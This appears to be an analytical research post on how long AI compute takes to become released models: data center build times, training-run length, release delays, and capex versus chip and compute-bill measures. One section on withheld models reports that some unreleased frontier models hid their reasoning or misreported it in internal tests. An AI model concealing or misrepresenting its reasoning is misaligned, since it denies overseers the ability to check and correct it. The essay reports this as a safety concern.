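Abilene has grown much faster than the press once expected, although it is often used as an example of delay. Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would install 16,000 GB200s there by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. The 64,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s if the report counted GPUs singly, or about 325,000 if it counted them in pairs. The site passed the higher figure by May 2026, and by November it had three to six times the expected total. The report may have covered only part of the project, but a forecast of OpenAI's computing power in 2026 based on it would still have been far too low.

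Most surprises are delays. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported, using satellite analysis from the company SynMax, that about 40% of projects due that year were running late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where Oracle is building ten buildings for OpenAI. Delivery was due in the second half of 2026, but by early April the builders had cleared only six plots and started work on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said construction was on schedule.

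SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says that the company relies only on observation rather than permits or interviews. This makes SynMax hard for developers to mislead, though it can't see work done indoors. Epoch AI used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about Shackelford, projecting the first capacity for January 2027.

A report from the data company Sightline Climate, covered in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), found that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction in February, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

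Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of these projects were never going to open in 2026. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 300 megawatts due that year, but its website has little on it except a contact button. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecast of what the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by only about 1%, and its forecast of leased capacity by under 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them, but SynMax, a competitor that does report many delays, also found that most projects claimed for 2026 were unlikely to open that year. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), developers claimed that nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026, but only about 200, totaling 10 gigawatts, were likely to.

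About two thirds of the announced capacity was therefore never useful for predicting capacity in 2026. Once a large builder has broken ground, the usual delay seems to be a few months, as at Abilene and New Carlisle, though projects occasionally go badly wrong when a site depends on a power plant or pipeline that hasn't been built yet.

### Whether bigger sites take longer

The next table lists the first phase of nine data centers by size, to show whether larger ones take longer to open. Data for the two smallest come from a copy of Epoch AI's records that Globaia (2026) published, and the Jeffersonville start date comes from Epoch AI's *Meta Jeffersonville*.

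| First phase | IT power (megawatts) | Construction began | Months to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, San Antonio | 19 | By February 2022 | 28 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 | By January 2024 | 18 |
| Google, Omaha | 79 | November 2021 | 28 |
| OpenAI, Abilene | 103 | May 2024 | 16 |
| xAI, Colossus 1 | 139 | April 2024 | 4 |
| Meta, Jeffersonville | 178 | February 2024 | 28 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | 239 | February 2025 | 8 |
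| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 321 | April 2023 | 30 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 | February 2024 | 16 |

Size explains almost none of the difference in build time between these projects. New Carlisle's first phase was 20 times as large as San Antonio's and opened in a little over half the time. SynMax studied a much larger sample of 138 US projects due in 2025 and also found that large campuses finished at least as fast as smaller facilities. However, large campuses made up 94% of that sample, so there were few smaller facilities to compare them with. The median build in the sample was five months shorter than in SynMax's older data.

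The start date seems to matter more than the size. All the sites in the table that broke ground before 2024 took at least 28 months, and most of the later ones were much quicker. Companies were in less of a hurry before the AI boom, and their later urgency could be hiding a real effect of size on build time. The table also makes recent construction look faster than it is, because a project that began in 2025 can appear in it only if it was fast. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* describes a Louisiana site where land clearing began in December 2024 and which still had no computing capacity in the fall of 2026.

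A whole campus takes longer to build than its first building. xAI offers the cleanest comparison because it used similar methods twice. It had 100,000 H100-equivalents running at Colossus 1 after about four months, and 1.1 million at Colossus 2 after about 15. Eleven times the computing power therefore took about 11 months longer, close to the extra year per tenfold increase that Edelman and Ho propose. At Abilene, going from one building to eight added 13 months.

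These are only two cases, and the reason may not be the one Edelman and Ho give. Abilene's later buildings came later largely because work on them started later. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 each took about 16 months from their own land clearing, the same as Building 1 (though it used that similarity to support its estimate of their opening date). A company with enough money, workers and electricity could start more buildings at once, or spread them over several sites as Anthropic has done. So scale adds delay mainly when a company wants its computing power in one place, and how much it needs to do that depends on how it trains its models.

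So far, longer waits for full campuses have not slowed the growth of the largest site. The record size has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's simulations of the errors in its data gave a range of 2.3× to 5.1× a year. Its latest ranking, from late November 2026, lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is also growth of 3.3× a year from Colossus 1 in September 2024.

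The next year will probably be slower. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa and then Hyperion would bring the record back to its trend. Cedar Rapids already seems to be behind schedule. Epoch AI had projected that it would have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, enough for third place, but it is not among the five largest sites in the late November ranking. Hyperion should open around January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If it does, it will have taken three years from land clearing, the longest so far for a site Meta planned from the start as a giant AI cluster.

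## How long it takes to turn a running cluster into a released model

xAI had 100,000 H100s running at Colossus by September 2, 2024. It released Grok 3, which it trained there, on February 17, 2025, five and a half months later. At Abilene, OpenAI took about seven months to get from the full opening of the first building to the release of GPT-5.5. It probably took no more than nine months to get from the opening of the second building to GPT-6 Astra. Alderson had allowed at least six months for training alone and about 12 for the whole trip from TSMC to release, which looks slightly slow for these three models.

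These cases are probably faster than most, because each was an early run on a new cluster, and a company that has just paid for a cluster wants to use it at once. Companies release other models months after training them, or build them from a base model they pretrained a year or two before.

### The dates that are known

The table combines dates from the companies and their executives with Epoch AI's estimates of when clusters opened. A blank cell means the date is unknown.

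| Model | Cluster running | Latest training data | Pretraining ended | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | | | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 |
| Gemini Ultra | | | After May 10, 2023 | February 8, 2024 |
| Grok 3 | September 2, 2024 | | Early January 2025 | February 17, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | | August 2025 | | December 11, 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | | | February 5, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | Before February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 (partners only) |
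| GPT-5.5 | September 26, 2025 | February 2026 | | April 23, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | | July 2026 | | July 23, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2025 | August 6, 2026 | | September 3, 2026 (limited at first) |

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training "in August or so". Elon Musk announced on X in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete. Google said at its developer conference in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, so the general release of Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, came at most nine months after its training ended.

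Most of the newer dates come from the training data summaries that European Union law requires developers to publish for each model. Enforcement of this requirement began on August 2, 2026. The summary template includes a field for the latest date on which the developer collected training data. Training can't end before the last data is collected, so the time between that date and the release is the longest possible gap between the end of training and the release.

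OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives August 2025, about four months before release. The gap was two to three months for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5*, 2026) and exactly four weeks for Astra (OpenAI, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026, the month the model came out.

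Companies now seem to release models almost as soon as they finish them, but the dates are too vague to prove this. The research group AIAL, which grades the summaries, criticizes phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It also objects that Google covers whole families of models in one document, even when it trained them quite differently, which makes it hard to link a date to a specific Gemini model.

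The last data to arrive probably went into post-training. OpenAI's web crawler stopped collecting pages for GPT-5.5 in December 2025 and for Astra in May 2026, two or three months before each model's last data of any kind. The crawler dates may be closer to the end of pretraining than the dates of the last data, but a company can also add fresh pages late in a run. Anthropic also gives July 2026 as the date its crawler stopped collecting pages for Opus 5, and pages that recent are very unlikely to have been in the bulk of its pretraining.

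GPT-5.5 has the most complete record from building site to release. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) confirms that OpenAI trained it at Abilene on GB200 systems. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it was already running early training work there. Land clearing began in May 2024, and Building 1 was in full operation 16 months later. The crawler stopped in the 19th month, the last data arrived in the 21st, and the model came out after about 23 months, so construction took more than twice as long as everything that followed.

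Research for the model may have begun as long ago as construction of the data center. Brockman told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that GPT-5.5, then known by its codename Spud, was a new base containing "maybe two years worth of research".

Astra's dates are less certain. If Abilene's second building holds as many GPUs as the first, OpenAI had about 100,000 there from December 2025. In that case, a training run on more than 100,000 GPUs is very unlikely to have reached full size before then, which leaves about nine months for training, testing and release. If OpenAI needed Buildings 3 and 4, which opened in late May, the largest phase of the run had about three months.

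### How long a run should last

A company can get more computing work out of a cluster by running training for longer. But if it can't change the chips or the methods during the run, it finishes with old technology. There is a simple way to calculate the best length for a run given this tradeoff.

Suppose the model must be ready at time T and the run starts at time S. Chips and methods improve at a steady rate g, and the run keeps whatever was available at its start. The useful computing work it does is then proportional to

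e^(gS) × (T − S).

The first factor rises if the company waits for better technology, and the second falls because less time is left. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

g(T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1/g.

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the rate at which technology improves. At that length, starting a day later would gain as much from better technology as it would lose in training time.

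Epoch AI estimates that better methods triple the value of a given amount of compute each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance as it did the year before. The combined growth rate, g, is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

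Training runs have been getting closer to this limit. In a sample of 38 large language models, each among the five largest by compute when it was released, training time grew 1.4× a year from 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

A run somewhat shorter or longer than the ideal loses little. By the same formula, a run of six or twelve months does 94% as much useful work as the ideal one. A three-month run does only 67% as much, but it lets the company wait over five months longer than the ideal run would before choosing its chips and methods. A company that is unsure what its researchers will discover in that time might reasonably accept the loss.

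The best length is also shorter for a company whose clusters are growing quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year. If the cluster's size is fixed at the start of a run, g is ln 4 + ln 3, or about 2.5, and the best run lasts less than five months. Epoch AI leaves this effect out of its main estimate because a company can add new chips partway through a run with some engineering effort.

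Recent runs seem closer to five months than to nine. Grok 3's pretraining took four months at most if it began when Colossus was ready. Epoch AI's trend implies runs of about six months by April 2026. If GPT-5.5's run had taken that long and begun when Building 1 opened, only a month would have remained for everything else before release. OpenAI may have started the run on the first racks before the building was finished, but a shorter run seems more likely.

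*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023) challenges the whole argument. Its author, a student working with mentors at Epoch AI, started with 746 training runs and kept the 95 with enough information. The longest lasted six months. This ruled out only the shortest limit in Epoch AI's original theory, 5.4 months, which applied if budgets grew and technology improved. If only hardware improved, the limit was three and a half years.

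The data fit the reasoning behind the limits much worse. The average run used a GPU over two and a half years old, which roughly halved the run's performance per dollar. Researchers who were delaying runs to get better chips would presumably have used new ones. There was also no sign that longer runs used less efficient hardware. Several people at EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they didn't plan around future chips because improvements come in large jumps that are hard to predict. A new generation appears only every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually gains nothing. The chips also keep their value after the run, whereas the theory treats them as if they were used once.

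These are good objections to the theory as a description of what researchers do, but much of the evidence comes from small projects. To check whether larger runs behaved differently, the study looked at those above 1e20 operations, but GPT-4 took about 200,000 times that much. The biggest labs now also train on new hardware, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. And runs can stay within a limit that nobody calculates, because a company that wants its model early will stop well before nine months.

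The same study cites a claim from EleutherAI that OpenAI changed the hardware during GPT-4's training, which lengthened the run. If so, the assumption that everything is fixed at the start was already wrong for one of the most important runs of 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, companies will need more chips to keep up the same pace of growth. They could build clusters faster or spread a run over several clusters.

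### Why one base model can last for years

Nesov thinks OpenAI built GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained base model. If pretraining ended in January 2024, GPT-4o came out four months later, o3 after 15 months and GPT-5.1 after 22. OpenAI has not confirmed that the three share a base model, but they could, given how it makes models.

OpenAI can repeat post-training on the same base with more compute or newer methods. Brockman told Kantrowitz to expect this with GPT-5.5 and said its first release would be an early version of what was to come.

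While further training of the same base model brings large gains, as it did after reasoning models appeared in 2024, a company has little reason to replace that base. A new pretraining run would occupy chips for months, and the company may gain little from it without a larger cluster and servers that can run a larger model cheaply. The company has more reason to replace the base when a new generation of chips arrives in large numbers, as happened at Abilene.

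OpenAI's recent documents suggest that it now replaces its base models much more often. OpenAI states that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are each "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If that means each has a new base, OpenAI introduced three in less than nine months, after apparently relying on one for almost two years. In that case, the GB200 systems Nvidia credits for GPT-5.2 could have helped with its pretraining as well as the later stages.

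However, this is legal language and may not match what engineers mean by a base. Brockman described GPT-5.5 as two years of research coming to fruition, which makes it sound like a much bigger change than a second new base in five months.

Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore be a later release of GPT-5.2, which would explain how it came out only eight weeks later. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a summary for the Luna version but not for Sol. AIAL suggests that Luna might be the base for Sol. Sol could also be a later release of GPT-5.5, in which case the earlier summary would already cover it.

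Anthropic's published training cutoffs offer similar clues. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An earlier version of the page gives August 2025 for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Models that share a base normally share a cutoff, but models with the same cutoff can have different bases, because a company can train several models on one collection of text. Fable 5 is probably an example, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of a new model, far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing software exploits.

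Reusing a base model makes it hard to say what a release cost or how long it took. If Nesov is right, one pretraining run supported new flagship models for 18 months. Charging the whole cost of that run to GPT-4o would make it look expensive and GPT-5.1 look almost free. When a company releases a new base, several improvements it has saved up can reach users on the same day, though the computing behind them grew gradually.

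### The wait before release

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman described this as a deliberate six-month delay. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, partly to have a well-tested system for serving a language model by the time GPT-4 was ready. The company had to pay its 200 or so early testers to use ChatGPT, and by then its own staff, used to GPT-4, saw little but flaws in the older model.

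People who tried ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 were judging OpenAI by a model it had already surpassed. Anyone who matched GPT-4's capability to the computing power available in March 2023 would have been off by at least seven months, plus the time it took to train the model.

Grok 3 came out only about six weeks after its pretraining ended. Post-training takes some time for any model, but part of the difference comes from companies' choices about how much testing to do and whether to wait for more servers. OpenAI ran its full set of safety evaluations on GPT-5.5 and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card*. Even so, the model came out less than three months after the last training data arrived.

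Dangerous abilities can delay a release further. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra testing after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organizations on September 3, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. It kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

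According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work, but did not release it generally because of its skill at exploiting software flaws.

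The public got a comparable model on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra safeguards. If Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, it passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. So the public got most of these abilities 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, and in June still didn't have the cybersecurity abilities that had caused the delay.

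### Models that companies keep to themselves

By November 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies should release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer only products built with them.

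Mills's sources are anonymous and the article gives no test scores, so the size of the gap can't be determined. There is little doubt that a gap exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

Unreleased models make existing compute look less productive than it is, because estimates of a company's computing capacity include the chips that trained them, but public charts of capability leave out the models. How much this matters depends on whether the wait before release is getting longer.

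Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent pace of the best public models. If the company always waits 15 weeks to release a model, its best released model scores about four points lower than its best internal one, but still improves by 14 points a year. Now suppose the wait grows from one month to six over the course of a year. The models released at the start and end of that year were finished only seven months apart, so the public score rises by about eight points. Progress would appear to have slowed by roughly 40%, even though the internal pace hadn't changed. If the company stopped releasing new models, the public score would stay flat even if its computing power kept growing.

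Dating each model by its first internal use would avoid this error, but companies rarely disclose that date, though Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. The last date in a training-data summary is a rough substitute, and using it would move Astra's date back by no more than four weeks. This doesn't work for a model that a company never puts on the market, since there may be no public summary.

It would also be too generous to count an unreleased model as finished. If the developer can't control a model, its post-training has failed or is still going on. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. A company might need another six months of research and computing to fix that, and a fair estimate of what it took to make the model would include that work.

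Some of the compute used for withheld models later helps improve released ones. Anthropic used models that aren't on the market to write some of the training data for Opus 5, and OpenAI used specialized internal models in the same way for Astra. Other models also played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. A company that stopped selling its best model could still use it to improve the ones it sells, so its public models might keep getting better for some time.

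Safety work can also delay a model before training begins. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had postponed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Outsiders couldn't detect such a delay from the release date or the date of the last training data, so the cluster would seem to have taken longer to produce a model.

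## Which measure of spending is being compared

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent 84% more on capex than a year earlier. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5× a year, and Anthropic's spending on compute about 4× a year. The lag between spending and a model differs across these measures, though people call all of them AI spending and compare any of them with the latest models. Money spent on an empty building may come two years or more before the resulting model, while money spent renting chips for a training run may come only weeks before.

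The table lists six common measures. The times in the last column are rough sums of the delays in the previous two sections, for a model that a company trains from scratch on a new cluster.

| Measure | What it records | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Contracts and promises, on the day of signing or announcement | 2 years or more |
| Capex | Buildings, power equipment and chips, roughly as they arrive | 2–3 years for early building work, about 1 year for chips |
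| Chips sold | Chip companies' revenue, converted into computing power | 7–15 months |
| Installed capacity | Chips that have power and are ready to use | 5–9 months |
| A lab's compute bill | The cost of the computing a lab uses, as it uses it | 0–9 months |
| Training compute | The operations that went into one model | 0–9 months |

### Commitments grow without any new chips

Anthropic's commitments show that these totals are only loosely related to usable computing power. On October 26, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the company's future spending on compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. One week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported a figure of $895.4 billion from an amended filing. Some of the increase was new business, such as a $6.8 billion rise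 that week in Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud. Most of it probably came from a wider definition, since Anthropic had left its overall total blank in October, and the November figure covers leases as well as purchases, including deals signed after September.

Less than 8% of the latest total of $900.9 billion falls due by September 2027. Some of the contracts in Forlini's total start between 2028 and 2031, so they can't have contributed to any model on sale in 2026.

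Even a contract that has begun may supply little computing at first. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI calculated from CoreWeave's accounts that in early 2026 Meta was paying at a rate of at most $800 million a year, or no more than about a third of that average.

### Four totals for the same year's capex

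*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds up the capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. It forecasts more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from these companies' operations for the first time. Other totals for 2026 are lower. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives $770 billion, projected from the spending trend up to the first quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves out Oracle and adds up the other four companies' own forecasts, which came to $720–740 billion in October. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave nearly $700 billion in April.

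Timing explains part of the spread, because the four companies in Fitzgerald's total raised their forecasts by about $80 billion between January and July. Differences in what each source counts as spending explain more of it. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures imply that the four companies spent about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI's figure for that quarter is $156.1 billion. Epoch AI may be including Oracle, and the two sources may treat leases differently.

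Because of these differences, taking each year's spending from a different source can distort the growth rate. Growth is about 80% from Van Nieuwerburgh's $400 billion for 2025 to Fitzgerald's $730 billion for 2026, but about 100% if both years come from Van Nieuwerburgh.

Comparisons of cost per gigawatt can also mislead, because sources count power differently. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, based on the power of the whole site. Epoch AI's estimate is $38 billion, but it counts only the power of the computing equipment. On that definition, Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt, nearly 30% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

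### Buildings first, chips later

The building and its power supply make up about a third of the cost of the campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes. Companies spend that money before they buy the chips, so capex and chip purchases can grow at quite different rates.

Suppose a company pays $13 billion for each campus in the year it starts building and $28 billion for that campus's computing equipment a year later. It starts one campus in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and none in the fourth.

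| Year | Spent on buildings and power | Spent on computing equipment | Total capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| 2 | $26 billion | $28 billion | $54 billion |
| 3 | $52 billion | $56 billion | $108 billion |
| 4 | $0 | $112 billion | $112 billion |

In the fourth year, capex rises by only 4% while spending on computing equipment doubles. Someone who watched only total capex would think the company had stopped expanding just as its biggest delivery of chips arrived. In the first year, they would have thought it was adding computing capacity, when it had spent $13 billion and still had nothing to train a model on.

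Late construction also moves capex from one year to another. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. Microsoft presumably counts a leased building as capex only when the landlord hands it over, so a delay makes spending look lower in 2026 and higher in 2027, even though its plans haven't changed.

Much of the capex has little to do with frontier models. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capex that year would go to its core business, which includes the AI systems that choose posts and advertisements. This gives only a rough idea of how Meta divides its AI spending. Epoch AI points out that if 70% of Meta's capex went to AI, these systems might account for as little as 30% of that AI spending, or for much more. Amazon's capex also includes spending on its retail business.

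Capex totals for the big five leave out some relevant spending. They exclude CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Van Nieuwerburgh also describes a shift towards joint ventures and special-purpose companies that own data centers and lease them to technology companies, which keeps some of the cost out of the tenants' capex.

### Sold, delivered, assembled, installed

Chip sales are a better guide to computing power than capex because they leave out land and concrete. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so a chart shows a sharp slowdown if it starts in 2023 but steady growth if it starts in 2024.

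Nobody can use a chip until some time after its sale, because the buyer may be a server assembler and the finished servers then have to reach a data center. Epoch AI assumes this gap is six weeks to six months, most likely three months, but says there is little detailed evidence about it.

Even a short gap matters when sales are growing fast, because a large share of all chips is new. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which only 3.4 million were running. For Meta, it estimates 2.3 million owned and 1.7 million running. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If installation took the usual three months, most of the chips shipped late in the quarter would have started running near the end of the year.

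The gap also changes over time. The GB200's cooling problems left many delivered servers unused for months in early 2025, so sales figures for that period overstate running capacity more than usual.

Using one typical delay for every chip causes an error in the other direction. In an example from Epoch AI, two thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start running almost immediately. If the total number sold triples every year, assuming a one-year delay for every chip gives a running share of 33%. The true share is 56%, because all of the quickly installed chips are running, as are a third of the others.

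Companies probably aren't accumulating a large and growing stock of unused chips. They might buy early to secure supply, but they would eventually stop paying for chips they couldn't install, and sales would fall. Strong sales in 2026 are therefore decent evidence that installation faced no severe, lasting bottleneck in 2025, but weaker evidence about the most recent months.

### How much reaches a frontier lab

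Most AI chips in operation are neither owned nor used by frontier labs. The next table uses Epoch AI's median estimates to narrow down from all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 to those used in a single training run. The last row, for GPT-6 Astra, is included for scale because OpenAI trained that model in 2026.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20 million | 100% |
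| Running, with a three-month delay | 16 million | 80% |
| In use by the five best-equipped labs | 6.1 million | 31% |
| In use by OpenAI | 1.7 million | 9% |
| In use by OpenAI for research and training | 0.9 million | 4–5% |
| A training run on 100,000 GB200 chips, as for Astra | 0.25 million | 1% |

The row for the five labs is the least certain. It includes 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but the true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Some of that runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some goes to outside companies, including Anthropic. DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and other Google products that use AI. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind is 46% of Google's running chips, with a range of 32% to 67%.

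So more than two thirds of the chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025 were either not running yet or doing other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models. This makes total chip sales a poor measure of what went into frontier models. It also means the leading labs' computing power could grow faster than chip production for a while if they took a larger share of the chips. The five labs in the table had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so their combined computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

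### What a lab pays

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI explains that outside investors pay for the infrastructure in advance and the labs repay them over time. The lag before a model's release is therefore longer when measured from the investors' spending than from the labs' payments. For GPT-5.5, construction at Abilene began almost two years before the release, and Oracle started delivering chips ten months before. OpenAI's payments for using the site would have begun around the time the first building started running, at most several months before release.

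A lab's compute bill comes only shortly before the models it pays for. Adding a two-year delay because data centers take that long to build would count the construction time twice.

A company that owns its chips records the whole purchase as capex at once, then spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. xAI spent $6 billion of capex on its first Colossus data center in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that depreciating this over a six-year life would add about $1 billion a year to expenses. Comparing xAI's capex with OpenAI's rent would make xAI's spending look high in 2024 and very low afterwards.

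Capex pays for several years of use, while a yearly cloud bill pays for only one, so the labs' bills look small beside capex. In 2025, OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing and Anthropic paid $6.8 billion, together under 6% of the five big companies' capex that year.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $433 million for all of 2023. For the first half of 2026 it was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, about three times the first-quarter figure.

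Anthropic's computing power probably grew less than that, because about half of the third-quarter bill was for more expensive short-term compute. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, the quarter's $10 billion would buy only as much as $7.5 billion at long-term prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper capacity from data centers that its partners will build for it. Its computing power could then grow faster than its bill.

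Google's deal with SpaceX suggests that the difference in price can be large. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI presumes these are Blackwell chips, equal to about 280,000 H100s. That works out at

$920 million / (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50

per H100-equivalent per hour. Long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. The market price has risen since then, by around 30% in early 2026, but that explains only a small part of a threefold difference.

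### Training models and serving customers

A lab's compute spending covers both running models for customers and developing new ones, and the split changes. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, including training, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. So about 60% of its compute spending could have helped make a model.

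The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research and development seems to have fallen from roughly three quarters in 2024 (about $5 billion of $6.8 billion) to about half in 2025. Total compute spending grew 2.4-fold, but the research and development part grew only 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold, depending on which estimate for 2025 is right. The 2024 figure is partly a guess, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. Still, using OpenAI's total compute bill to explain its models would probably exaggerate the growth in what it spent on making them.

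AI sales can grow without taking a proportional amount of computing power away from research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6×, because newer chips are much better at this work than their operations per second suggest. A lab could in principle serve more customers with fewer chips. But Epoch AI also thinks demand for model-generated text is growing about tenfold a year, more than enough to use up the added capacity.

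### Why the growth rates can all be right

| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Capex of four companies, third quarter of 2026 | 1.8× in a year |
| Computing power of chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× a year |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | 3× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× a year |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× a year |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4× a year |
| Training compute of leading models, older estimate | 4–5× a year |

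These rates are compatible after adjusting for falling prices and for the difference between chip sales and the total stock. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so capex growth of 1.84× would by itself make the computing power of new chips grow about 2.4×, close to the rate for chip sales. The stock grew faster than sales because it was still catching up with the surge of 2023, and its growth has since slowed to 2.6× a year.

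The same 30% improvement turns OpenAI's threefold growth in spending into nearly fourfold growth in computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry because they started with a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15–20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025.

Training compute for a single model can grow even faster if a lab trains for longer or devotes a larger share of its chips to the run. However, the 4–5× figure comes from an older Epoch AI analysis and may not hold for 2026.

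The growth rates can't stay this far apart for long. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two labs began with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grew a third faster than the total every year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry.

### When a cluster changes users

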